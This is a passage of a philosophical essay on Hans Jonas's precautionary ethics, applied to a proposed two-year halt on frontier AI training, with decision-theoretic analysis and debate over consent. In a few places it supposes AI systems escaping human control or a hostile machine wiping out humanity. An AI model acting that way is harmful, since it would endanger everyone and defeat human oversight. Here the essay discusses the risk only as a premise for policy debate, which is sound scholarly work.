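Jonas's claim that fear can lead to action is partly psychological, and researchers have tested it many times with "fear appeals", messages that describe a threat to try to change people's behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study had a group that received a fear appeal and a comparison group.

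The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was modest but fairly consistent. Fear appeals had no effect in only a few of the conditions studied and backfired in none. The messages worked better if they told people what they could do about the threat, and if they presented it as severe and likely to affect the audience. They also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as having a medical test, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

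Other researchers are less confident. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, found only six experiments that measured actual behaviour and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only among people who believed they could do something effective, by about 0.31 standard deviations. This is too little evidence to settle the matter, but it supports the worry that fear without a remedy is useless.

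Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor* ("The wisdom of fear"), makes the same point in defence of Jonas. He borrows the Spanish anthropologist Yayo Herrero's remark that fear paralyses people only when they don't know where to run. In his example, a doctor tells a patient with gangrene that she must lose her foot to save her leg. Fear of the greater loss makes the smaller one acceptable and gives her something definite to do. But if the doctor is wrong, she loses the foot for nothing. Coronel Tarancón therefore accepts only fears that the international scientific community endorses. This condition suits climate change better than advanced AI, about which experts disagree widely.

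Research on climate messages is mixed. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, had students read articles about global warming that ended either with disaster or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the bleak version. But Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, found that news of progress in cutting emissions weakened the sense of risk and distress that motivates people to do more.

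In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Stirring up negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most, by 12.1 per cent. But sharing a post takes little effort, and none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that earned real trees. Several made them do less. Writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later increased support for climate policies more than any other intervention, though only by 2.6 per cent. This result should interest Jonas's defenders because the exercise resembles the one he recommends, in that it asks people to think of somebody in the future as a person to whom they owe something.

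Experiments on fear of AI have so far shown more about opinions than about action. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This counts against the charge that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, but it does not show whether worried people act on their worry.

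The health experiments suggest some caution here. A smoker can stop smoking, but a frightened citizen can do little about a distant laboratory beyond voting, campaigning and joining others who are worried. Officials and engineers have more direct options. So Jonas's claim is most plausible when the warning comes with a specific measure. Even then, fear may produce the wrong action, as when a laboratory hurries because its managers fear a rival.

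### Why Jonas thought progress could wait

Jonas's main answer to the anti-progress charge comes from an essay about medicine, *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969). Doctors often justified risky experiments by pointing to the patients the results would save. Jonas asked whether society's need for cures gives it a right to anyone's body.

Jonas distinguished saving a society from improving it. An epidemic that threatened to destroy a society might justify extraordinary demands on its members. Cancer and heart disease are terrible for the people who have them, but societies have always survived them. Reducing the deaths they cause would be an improvement, and Jonas thought nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself, or to let others sacrifice him, for an improvement. He called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment" and saw nothing sacred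 in its pace. He argued that our descendants have a right to inherit a planet we have not plundered, but no right to new miracle cures.

Jonas allowed research on human subjects, but he wanted volunteers who understood its purpose and made it their own. He wanted researchers to start with scientists and turn last to people who were poor, ignorant or confined. He thought sick people should take part only in research on their own disease. He accepted that these rules would slow progress against disease. In his view, society could survive that, but losing its moral values would make even the greatest medical successes worthless.

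Andreessen counts deaths from delay as murder. Jonas would reply that failing to provide a cure takes nothing from the patient, whereas ruining the world for later generations destroys something that was theirs.

Jonas's reply that progress is optional is strong against people who would force others to serve progress, but weaker as a defence of a ban. If progress is optional, no one may force me to be a subject in an experiment. It does not follow that a government may stop a willing researcher from looking for a cure or a willing patient from taking it, which is more than declining to help. Progress may also be optional for a society but not for a patient who will die next year without it. To justify the ban, Jonas must add that the research itself endangers everyone. This is false for most medical research, and for advanced AI it is the point in dispute.

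### Mortality as a blessing

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from very long lives. In his 1992 essay *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, Jonas questioned whether such lives would be a benefit.

Jonas starts from two senses in which living things are mortal: they can die at any moment, and they must die eventually. The first is a burden because an organism must keep working to stay alive, constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas thinks this constant risk of death is also why life matters to living things, since a being that could not die would have nothing at stake.

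Jonas considers the certainty of death a blessing. He repeats the point of his 1972 essay, that old people have to make room for new ones, and adds a reason that concerns the long-lived themselves. Because a mind can hold only so much, he argues, people who lived for many centuries would either lose their early memories, and with them part of who they were, or keep their memories and live in the past, as strangers to the present. Jonas was in his late eighties when he wrote this, and he no longer felt at home in much of the art around him.

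But Jonas did not think people should accept every death. He regarded the fight against premature death, from hunger or disease for example, as a proper task for civilisation, but he objected to extending the natural lifespan. He can therefore concede part of the anti-progress objection, that a delay which let people die young of curable diseases would be a real loss. He would leave most of Bostrom's 1,400 years out of the calculation, because they lie beyond the natural lifespan.

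If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. That is still far higher than Jonas would allow, so his view of mortality cannot support a halt without his separate claim that nobody may gamble with humanity.

Jonas's argument has other gaps. An 80-year-old who wants another century might agree that the world needs children and still ask why she should have to die to make room for them. If boredom or loss of memory is the problem, people could decide for themselves when they have had enough. A society worried about having too few newcomers might lengthen lives by several decades and still have plenty of births. Jonas gives good reasons to doubt that an endless life would be wonderful, but much weaker reasons to prevent people from trying a longer one.

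### Against utopia

The argument with Bloch at the end of Jonas's book is also about progress, in this case political progress. Jonas objects to Bloch's utopia on three levels.

Jonas doubts that the earth could support the abundance that Bloch expected technology to provide for everybody. He goes through the limits on food, raw materials and energy. Even an unlimited source of energy would leave the problem of the heat released by using it.

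He also doubts that utopia would be good to live in. Bloch imagined that people freed from necessary work would devote themselves to activities they chose, as some now do with hobbies. Jonas replies that a hobby is enjoyable partly because it is a break from work that matters. If it became a person's whole occupation, and the state had to organise it to keep people busy, it would lose its spontaneity and freedom, and nothing real would depend on doing it well. This objection bears on the hope that superintelligence will do all the necessary work, though many people who live on pensions or inherited money seem to find plenty to do.

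Jonas objects most deeply to the idea that real human beings have yet to arrive. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that for Jonas human freedom is open to both good and evil in every age, and no new society will change this. If earlier generations were only a preparation for something better, their lives would have no worth in themselves.

None of this requires people to put up with injustice. Jonas wants to "unhook the demands of justice, charity, and reason from the bait of utopia". He doesn't reject progress as such either. He says that the "headlong race" is over, but "not of course" guarded progress. He could answer the case of the serf who has never known freedom by saying that serfdom is an evil the serf already suffers, so the serf needs no picture of a perfect society to want to escape it. This is a fair answer for serfdom, but it works less well for goods whose absence people don't notice.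 Before the invention of anaesthetics, for example, few people thought of painless surgery as something they were missing. According to Franzini Tibaldeo, Jonas later admitted that he had been too harsh on Bloch because he feared political movements would exploit Bloch's philosophy.

Jonas's text contains a partial reply to Apel's complaint about emancipation, because he wants to preserve more than bare survival. He writes that present people must watch over future people's capacity to be truly human, which includes taking responsibility for themselves. Chernilo compares this with Jürgen Habermas's ethics. Habermas, like Apel, thinks that everybody affected by a decision should have a say in it. Jonas also takes into account people who have not been born and cannot speak in any debate. Franzini Tibaldeo finds the ethics of Apel and Habermas too formal and thinks it needs to involve people's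 emotions as well as their arguments.

But Jonas does not say clearly how much present people should sacrifice. Chernilo asks what Jonas would say to people who cannot lead a decent life now, and whose only way out may be to use resources that later generations will need. A ban on AI could raise the same question for a poor country that had hoped to use AI in place of doctors it cannot afford to train. Jonas is right that utopians may sacrifice the present to the future, but Chernilo thinks Jonas also ends up favouring the future over the present.

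### Whether the rule needs a tyrant

Jonas invited the charge of authoritarianism. He doubted that democratic voters would choose to consume less for the sake of people not yet born, and he thought capitalism encouraged them to consume more. He thought a Marxist state without the utopian dreams might do better, because it could teach frugality and share the sacrifice equally. He compared liberal democracy unfavourably with a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also wondered whether leaders might have to use Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell the people for the people's own good.

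The American historian of ideas Richard Wolin accuses Jonas of flirting with "educational dictatorship". Wolin thinks that Jonas doesn't trust ordinary citizens to want what is good, and that Jonas should offer compelling empirical evidence of a coming catastrophe before he considers emergency rule, even as a last resort.

Dinneen replies that critics have mistaken a warning for a recommendation. On his reading, Jonas describes the benevolent tyrant, as he describes ecological ruin, to frighten people into acting while they can still choose. If citizens limit themselves in time, no one will have to compel them. Jonas did write that he wanted the change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He also hoped the grim truth might inspire people without any lie. Franzini Tibaldeo agrees that Jonas's remarks about tyranny are provocative, but says he mentions it only as something to avoid.

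The reading fits much of the book, but Jonas's *Memoirs* count against it. Ferguson reports that Jonas says plainly there that survival will require certain limits on freedom, and that democracy and individualism are not the forms best suited to future challenges. He knew how this would sound, because Karl Popper had already accused him in public. He also said in a lecture that people might have to accept a temporary loss of freedom to survive physically. These are statements of opinion, and nothing in them suggests a warning he hoped would prove false.

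If Dinneen is right that Jonas exaggerated the case for tyranny to frighten people, readers may wonder whether he exaggerated other dangers too. People who know that a forecaster uses fear as a tool have a reason to believe him less, so his forecasts lose the credibility that Dupuy considers essential.

Coronel Tarancón defends Jonas differently, arguing that a generation that refuses to limit itself is also coercive, because it imposes the damage on later people, who have no vote. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing leaves everybody free. He adds that large companies already prevent elected governments from restricting them, and he wants institutions that combine scientific authority with democratic control. But this proposal assumes that scientists can agree about the danger and persuade the voters, which Jonas doubted.

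Jonas could have drawn a better argument from his own principles. He wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, and he thought that essence included freedom and responsibility. Chernilo points out that if self-government is what makes human life worth preserving, Jonas should be slower to give up on democratic decisions. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could remove might be a total loss by Jonas's standards, and his rule against risking such a loss would then apply to it.

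The charge is weaker within a country if the rule is applied to AI. Jonas doubted democracy because he was asking whole populations to consume less, every day, for the sake of strangers. A halt to the largest training runs would directly bind a few companies with very large data centres, and most voters would give up only benefits they do not have yet. Elected governments already restrict dangerous industries in this way. The problem is harder between countries, because a government enforcing a halt would have to threaten people who did not elect it.

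## Can a fear-first rule give an order when every option carries risk?

Sunstein's argument works only if every option carries the kind of danger that the rule forbids. The rule he criticises leaves the drug regulator in his example with no permitted choice, but Jonas's rule lets her weigh the deaths as she thinks best, since neither choice endangers humanity as a whole. To show that Jonas's rule can also forbid every choice, a critic needs a case in which each option might end humanity.

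Cases where every option carries risk are easy to find if a bare possibility of harm counts. Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because belief takes little effort and might win them heaven. A well-known reply is that a jealous rival god might shut out anyone who believed in Pascal's. The philosopher Neil Manson thinks precaution has the same weakness, as Clarke (2009) explains in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. In Manson's example, the United States cuts its carbon emissions to prevent a climate disaster, but the cuts might cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship, and the dictator might start a nuclear war. Both cutting emissions and not cutting them could then end humanity.

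On Guillaume's reading, a disaster only has to be possible for Jonas's rule to apply. If that is right, limiting the rule to cases where everything is at stake doesn't solve the problem, because somebody can always imagine a chain of events that leads from caution to extinction. A follower of Jonas therefore has to say how good the evidence for a disaster must be, as well as how large the disaster must be.

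### How much evidence a warning needs

In *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), Sandin, Peterson and colleagues make this repair for the legal principle. The charges are that the principle is ill-defined, absolutist, a mere value judgement and unscientific, and that it leads people to take more risks. They partly concede the first charge. Anyone using the principle must specify which hazards it covers, how much evidence it needs, what measures it calls for, and whether those measures are compulsory.

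Critics who call the precautionary principle absolutist say it would have to ban R&D Orange No. 17, a food colouring with a one in 10¹⁹ chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime. Sandin and colleagues reply that they know of no authoritative version that requires action without any evidence of a hazard. They suggest that lawmakers specify how strong the evidence must be, as a 1985 Swedish law did by requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation". Regulators could also adopt a de minimis rule, which ignores every risk below some very low probability. They would then only need to know whether a risk was above or below that threshold, not its exact probability.

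Sandin and colleagues reply to the charge that precaution creates new risks by arguing that this happens when people consider too small a part of the problem, a mistake that would mislead a follower of any rule. A country that considers pesticides but not famine will choose badly even if it calculates expected values. They recommend applying the precautionary principle to precautions themselves. This is sensible, but it leads to Sunstein's difficulty, since an official who finds that the precaution also fails the test still doesn't know what to do. Clarke, who had examined their defence in an earlier paper, concluded that it did not resolve the paradox.

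Their four questions do help make a proposal definite. Suppose the governments whose laboratories could train the most advanced AI models agree to a compulsory two-year halt on training any model above a set capability. People keep using existing models, and researchers keep studying how to make stronger ones safe. The hazard is human extinction, and only the question about evidence is difficult of the four. If the 2022 survey of AI experts is any guide, a de minimis rule wouldn't exclude the danger, because the survey's 10 per cent figure is far above any cut-off a regulator would choose.

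### Gardiner's conditions and a two-year halt

Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) instead turns precaution into a form of maximin, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Clarke thinks this escapes the paradox because the rule compares the options rather than testing each one alone.

Maximin is a poor rule for ordinary life, though. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who could take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash, so under maximin he should take the dull job. Gardiner avoids such results by using the rule only under Rawls's three conditions and a fourth of his own.

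One condition is that decision makers either have no probabilities or have good reason to distrust the ones they have. The halt probably meets it, since Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for assigning a probability here and the 2022 survey reports only opinions.

Another condition is that the decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Clarke considers this the most restrictive condition, because people usually appeal to precaution when the gains matter a great deal. Opponents of genetically modified crops accept that feeding the world is important, but argue that the crops won't do it or that other methods would. Gardiner takes these as arguments that the condition holds, which Clarke finds highly implausible.

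A two-year halt has a better chance of meeting this condition than a permanent ban, since it only postpones the gains. But the loss would not be small for a patient whom AI might have saved in the second year. Supporters of the halt can still use a reading by the economist Jonathan Aldred, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. He takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the halt meets the condition only for people who already accept Jonas's view of extinction, so the condition gives the halt no independent support.

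The rejected option must also have an outcome that people could hardly accept. Extinction is such an outcome, so the halt meets this condition. However, the condition depends on the cautious option guaranteeing something tolerable. Harsanyi's dull job in New York does, but a world without advanced AI may not.

Finally, the outcomes must be realistic. Gardiner admits that he has no principled way to separate realistic dangers from fanciful ones. The philosopher David Resnik's criteria for a plausible threat, which include coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent, offer some help. The threat from AI does fairly well on analogy, because people have often lost control of things they made or released, such as invasive species, but badly on precedent, because no machine has tried to wipe out humanity. Most supporters of a halt would say that waiting for a precedent defeats the purpose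 of precaution.

So Gardiner's principle supports the halt if the halt's worst case is tolerable and nobody gives great weight to two years of lost benefits. Some philosophers doubt that any single such rule can express what people mean by caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) gives the example of navigation, where sailors use a handful of precautions that nobody can rank from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) accepts worst-case reasoning but bases it on people's aversion to risk, not on their dislike of unknown probabilities. This would suit Jonas in one respect, because his rule could still apply once good probability estimates were available. The reason for caution would be how much people mind the worst outcome.

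### Steel's test of consistency

Critics of the precautionary principle argue that its weak form is empty and its strong form defeats itself. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel looks for a version between the two. His basic requirement is that uncertainty must not be a reason for doing nothing about a serious threat. A government then builds a particular rule from a kind of harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution. If the evidence that an activity may cause the harm meets the standard, the government must take the precaution.

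Steel also requires the rule to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the harm and standard of evidence that justify a precaution do not also count against that precaution. It is efficient if it selects the least costly of the consistent precautions. To build the rule, Steel tells officials to choose a safety target, treat any failure to reach it as the harm, and adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent answer.

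Steel's main example is climate change. Millions of people might suffer severe harm from a much warmer climate, whereas an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. Steel finds little basis for calling the tax a catastrophe, so a rule against catastrophes recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

Suppose the government applies the rule to the two-year halt, counting any serious loss of life as the harm and any conceivable mechanism as evidence. The rule then fails the consistency test, because the halt may deprive patients of a cure. Changing the harm to human extinction isn't enough, because a quarrel over the halt could conceivably lead to a nuclear war. If the government also requires a mechanism that many specialists regard as a serious danger, the case for halting still meets the standard, since many AI researchers fear losing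 control of such systems. Far fewer specialists expect a two-year halt to end humanity, so the rule now recommends the halt without also forbidding it.

The halt could still fail the efficiency test. If a government could reach the same safety target by inspecting every large training run and stopping only those that showed warning signs, the halt would be needlessly burdensome. Supporters of the halt would have to argue that nobody can yet recognise the warning signs in time.

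Manson makes two complaints in his review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He says that Steel never defines "catastrophic", so nobody can tell when an economic loss becomes as bad as a loss of health. A rule about extinction avoids this problem, but a rule that also protects humanity's "essence", as Jonas's does, makes it worse. Manson also fears that Steel counts the same danger two or three times, because he lets caution influence the scientists' standards of evidence, the government's choice of rule, and the regulator's decision. This could happen with AI if testers reported every doubtful result as dangerous to officials who were already leaning towards a halt. One remedy would be for the testers to report what they found and leave the caution to the officials.

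Under Steel's consistency test, a standard of evidence can allow the warning about AI and exclude the warning about the halt only if the evidence for the first is stronger. If the evidence for both is equally strong, every standard allows both warnings or excludes both, so no consistent rule is available. If the evidence that a halt would end humanity were stronger, a fear-first rule would require laboratories to build advanced AI.

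### When both courses threaten humanity

Forgoing advanced AI might leave a total stake exposed in three main ways. An engineered virus might spread that only a far better AI could have stopped in time. A war might break out, perhaps over the halt itself. Or a less careful rival might ignore the agreement and build the dangerous system first. In each case, developing AI and forgoing it both carry bad prognoses of the same kind, so Jonas's instruction to give priority to the bad prognosis does not determine which one should take priority.

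Recent writers on AI have not posed quite this problem. Henriques, who used Jonas in 2025 to defend a halt, considers mortal danger only from going ahead. Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on timing, sees mortal danger in both going ahead and waiting. But the deaths he expects without superintelligence are the ordinary deaths of people now alive, whose children will live on, so Jonas wouldn't count them as a total loss. Some of Bostrom's lesser worries do raise the hard case, such as the possibility that systems just short of general intelligence will help people make biological weapons while the world waits. A halt on systems above a set capability would leave the weaker ones in use if they fell below the limit.

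The risk from a halt depends heavily on its length. Suppose the chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 per cent a year, and an advanced AI would remove it entirely. A two-year halt then adds about 0.2 per cent to the risk, and a fifty-year halt adds about 5 per cent, which is comparable to the danger many people fear from AI. So critics can revive the paralysis objection most easily against the halt Jonas's text seems to require, which lasts until people can rule out the bad prognoses. Against a short halt, they have to show that a disaster is likely within those few years and that the forbidden system would have been ready to stop it.

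If they can show this, maximin no longer helps. The table uses made-up values of −100 for extinction, 0 for survival without the new AI, and 10 for survival with its benefits.

| | The new AI would kill everyone | Only the new AI could stop another disaster | Neither danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | −100 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The worst case is −100 in both rows, so maximin ranks the options equally. Some philosophers and economists prefer a rule called minimax regret, which measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each column and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 100 for training, in the first column, and 110 for halting, in the second, so the rule favours training. It would do so even if the benefit were 1 instead of 10. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes gives the same answer.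 This is awkward for a follower of Jonas, because when total stakes are equal on both sides, these rules make the choice depend on ordinary benefits, which he wanted to keep out of the matter. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who co-wrote the 2002 defence with four others, objects that minimax regret isn't precautionary at all, since it can select the option with the worse worst case.

The stakes may not be equal, however. A virus or a nuclear war might well leave survivors who could rebuild, but a hostile machine that was cleverer than people might look for them. If so, the worst case of halting is less bad than the worst case of training, and maximin favours the halt after all. Some worst cases are harder to rank. Clarke notes that people may be unable to agree whether extreme warming is worse than extreme famine. Jonas would have the same difficulty if one option risked human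 extinction and the other a worldwide tyranny, because he counts the loss of humanity's essence as total too.

### Comparing likelihoods

The most natural way to order risky options is to ask which disaster is more likely. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) examines a rule of this kind, which Martin Peterson formulated and Steel accepts as a consequence of his own view. Under this rule, one should choose the act less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough to matter.

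The rule requires only a ranking, not numerical probabilities. In Stefánsson's example, a decision maker considers cooling the planet by solar geoengineering. She can't say how much this would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe or increase the chance of some unforeseen one. Incomplete data and general theories may still give her reason to think the reduction is larger than the increase.

A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can depend on whether a rival would cheat. Suppose the most careful AI laboratory would run a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone if it went ahead now, but 8 per cent after a two-year halt for safety research, while a reckless rival would run a 20 per cent risk. If r is the chance that the rival uses the halt to build the system first, the risk after a halt is 8 + 12r per cent, which is more than 10 per cent if r is more than one in six. On these figures,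 the halt is safer only if the agreement keeps the chance that the rival cheats and wins below one in six.

Peterson's rule is flawed because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, as Boyer-Kassem (2017) points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*. If training had one route to extinction with a 4 per cent chance, and halting had three separate routes with a 2 per cent chance each, the rule would favour halting, even though halting's total risk would be nearly 6 per cent. A follower of Jonas should compare the total risks.

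Peterson, a co-author of the 2002 defence, argued four years later that the rule is incoherent, and proved that it contradicts some other principles that most people would want a decision rule to satisfy. Stefánsson strengthened the result. To see the problem in the case of AI, suppose that a regulator raises the permitted capability of AI models in a hundred small steps. Each step adds too little danger to count and brings some benefit, so she prefers each new limit to the one before. But the last limit is much more dangerous than the first, so she also prefers the first to the last, which makes her preferences circular.

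She could instead ignore any risk below a fixed level. This avoids the circle, but Stefánsson shows that she can then no longer judge policies one at a time, because fifty laboratories might each run a risk just below that level while together running a large one. She would have to assess together every policy she will ever consider, which nobody can do.

Boyer-Kassem answers Peterson by rejecting another of Peterson's principles, that a change in the chance of ordinary gains can always make up for some change in the chance of a fatal outcome. He thinks this misses the point of precaution, because fatal outcomes are of a different kind. Jonas would agree. The drawback is that any increase in the risk of extinction, however tiny, might then outweigh any benefit. Still, a rule this strict does not cause paralysis. It requires people to choose the course on which humanity is least likely to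 perish, and they can follow it whenever they can tell which course that is.

In this form, Jonas's rule can still guide a choice when every option carries risk, but he has to concede some trust in predictions. He gave the bad prognosis priority because long-range predictions are unreliable, and now he must rely on them to choose between two bad prognoses. He can refuse to use percentages, and perhaps he would accept a ranking by likelihood, since even his distinction between serious and idle warnings assumes one. If he refuses to rank the two prognoses at all, his rule can't tell us what to do. Stefánsson believes people almost always know enough to compare likelihoods.

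### Who creates the danger

John Weckert and Jim Moor, whose proposal Clarke discusses, try to solve this problem without using probabilities. Most people think the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. On this view, halting AI is the lesser wrong, because a government that halts it and then loses its people to a plague has only failed to prevent a disaster, whereas a laboratory that builds a machine that kills everyone has caused one.

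Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, describe a related view in which precaution is compulsory when someone imposes a grave risk on people who haven't consented to it. No one imposes a natural plague, so this rule also counts against training.

Clarke replies that the stronger duty doesn't always win. In his example, a curious civilian is about to set off a bomb, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock. Most people would throw the rock. The distinction also fails if halting AI development causes the danger, for instance if governments bomb a data centre and start a war.

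Jonas has a further reason not to rely on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. His model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn child, and a parent who lets the baby starve is hardly better than one who harms it. He sees the duty to keep humanity in existence as a duty of care, so people who fail to prevent a disaster are not excused because they didn't cause it.

### Reversible steps and open options

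Preferring reversible steps should require the least change to Jonas's view, because irreversibility was one of his own grounds for caution. A government can lift a halt on AI development after two years, or after two months if a plague breaks out. Laboratories can also delete a trained model, but only if it has not escaped and nobody has copied it.

Jonas's claim about momentum strengthens this argument, because it implies that restarting a halted technology is much easier than stopping one that is under way. Bostrom worries instead that a pause may become a ban that nobody formally chose. Past pauses in other fields may show which of them is right. But even a reversible halt doesn't protect anyone from an irreversible disaster that happens while it lasts. Reversibility settles the hard case only if people would see the other disaster coming in time to change course. They might see a slowly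 developing war coming in time, but probably not a fast-spreading virus. Jonas would also have to make the halt provisional, with a date on which it ends unless someone renews it.

Choosing the course that keeps more options open leads to much the same choice. After two years without the new models, people can still train them or keep waiting, but after a failed launch they have no options left. If a rival wins the race during the halt, though, the halt will have closed the options it was meant to keep open.

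The economist Alan Randall argues that a precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and that officials may act on weaker evidence if the precaution is likely to teach them more. On his view, a halt during which researchers test existing models and inspectors learn to detect secret training runs needs less justification than one in which everybody simply stops.

Jonas expected the uncertainty to last, so he needs a reason for keeping options open that doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will learn. He wanted later generations to be able to take responsibility for themselves, and they can do so only if they still have choices to make. This reason also limits how he may keep options open. It would permit a halt that inspectors could verify at a few very large data centres, but not one that needed a permanent worldwide police force, because that would take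 away the choices the halt was supposed to protect.

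## Who may accept the gamble, and whose losses count

Supporters of a pause often say that delay and extinction are losses of different kinds. If laboratories launch advanced AI twenty years late, people still get its benefits, but if they launch it too early and it kills everyone, nobody ever does. Critics answer that only humanity as a whole can make up for lost time, since a man who dies of kidney failure in the tenth year of the delay never gets his cure.

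Both claims are true, so the dispute is over how much his death should count compared with the loss of everyone, and who had the right to decide for him.

### Staking what belongs to other people

In a section of his book called "The Element of Wager in Human Action", Jonas asks when people may gamble with things that are not theirs. Strictly speaking, they should bet only what they own, but nobody could live by that rule, because almost everything people do affects others in ways they can't fully foresee. A woman who drives to the shops puts every pedestrian on the way at slight risk. So Jonas accepts that people will take chances with one another's interests, and forbids only doing so frivolously.

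He is much stricter about staking everything other people have, including their lives. The exception he considers is a statesman who takes his country into war. Jonas thinks the statesman may risk the whole nation to save it from destruction or slavery, but not to win it a glorious future, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

*Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a handout for students in Vienna, reprints the German wording, which adds two qualifications. Averting the greatest evil can justify staking everything only in some circumstances, and only if the gambler acts in the interest of the people he puts at risk. Jonas then says that the great ventures of technology fall outside the exception, because their promoters want to keep improving on what people have already achieved rather than to save what exists or remedy something unbearable.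 At their most ambitious, they hope for paradise on earth.

Jonas concludes that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence or essence. A nation that loses a war of survival may leave survivors, and other nations will go on, but a failed gamble with humanity leaves nobody for whose sake it could have been taken.

For Jonas, the agreement of everyone now alive would not justify the gamble. He treats an individual's right to suicide as open to debate, but he denies that humanity has such a right, because nobody can obtain the consent of people who would have lived later. A review in the Claremont Review of Books highlights his answer to a harder case, in which later generations have lost their human dignity and don't mind. Jonas replies that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation", because earlier people may have shaped their wishes. Even the consent of future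 people would therefore not settle the matter for him. This position protects them from manipulation, but it also lets a philosopher overrule what they want.

### Rescue or improvement

Jonas's exception covers rescuing people but not improving their lot. Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to a heart operation, which is plainly a rescue, so if the comparison holds, the launch might fall within the exception. If curing old age is an improvement, it falls outside, however large the benefit.

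Jonas would count it as an improvement, since he objected to extending the natural lifespan. But in his 1972 essay, he observed that people were starting to regard death as a malfunction that medicine might postpone, rather than as part of the nature of life. Anyone who thinks this way will see every death as a failed rescue and find the surgery analogy obvious.

Jonas's exception mentions remedying the unbearable as well as saving what exists, and some ordinary deaths fit that wording. Most parents would call a child's death from leukaemia unbearable, so Jonas can't dismiss all of medicine as a search for paradise. He can still say that curing leukaemia doesn't require staking everything, since researchers can look for a cure without risking the lives of people outside the trial.

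A patient usually accepts a very dangerous operation only when no gentler treatment exists. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, several readers suggested gentler alternatives to AI, including ageing research and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. But he thought that progress against ageing had been slow so far and that cryonics faced formidable social obstacles. He thought there was a fair chance that existing methods had preserved people well enough for decades, yet hardly anyone had signed up.

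That last observation counts against his analogy. If most people saw their eventual death as an emergency, more of them would presumably try a method that endangers nobody else. They may doubt that it works, or dislike the idea of waking up among strangers. Still, it is odd to conclude on their behalf that they should accept a large chance of everyone dying for the same benefit.

Death is a total loss for an individual, whether it comes at 35 or at 80. Bostrom can therefore say that each person already faces the loss of everything and that a launch offers a way out. For humanity, ordinary death has never been a total loss, because children replace the people who die. So ordinary death counts as a supreme evil only if the exception applies to individuals rather than to humanity. Jonas's example of the nation at war suggests that he had the group in mind, since people who fight for their nation's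 survival know that many of its members will be killed.

### Whether anyone has to ask

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying "not a word about consent", an omission he finds shockingly elitist. Häggström had already insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the Ethics of Risking Everything*. He admits that requiring it from literally everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

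Häggström's standard is weaker than the consent a surgeon needs. A surgeon may not operate on a man because most of his neighbours voted for it, but Häggström's standard is closer to a referendum, in which the majority binds the minority. It also leaves out people who are not yet born. Even so, it would require far more consent than anyone has sought so far. The hardest requirement to meet may be that the consent is informed, because experts disagree so widely about the danger.

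Someone could also demand consent for the delay. A patient who expects AI to save her might say that a halt takes away her only chance without her consent. Häggström could answer that a halt leaves her in the situation she was already in, whereas a launch would expose her to a new danger. That answer relies on the difference between harming people and failing to help them, which Jonas himself can't rely on very heavily.

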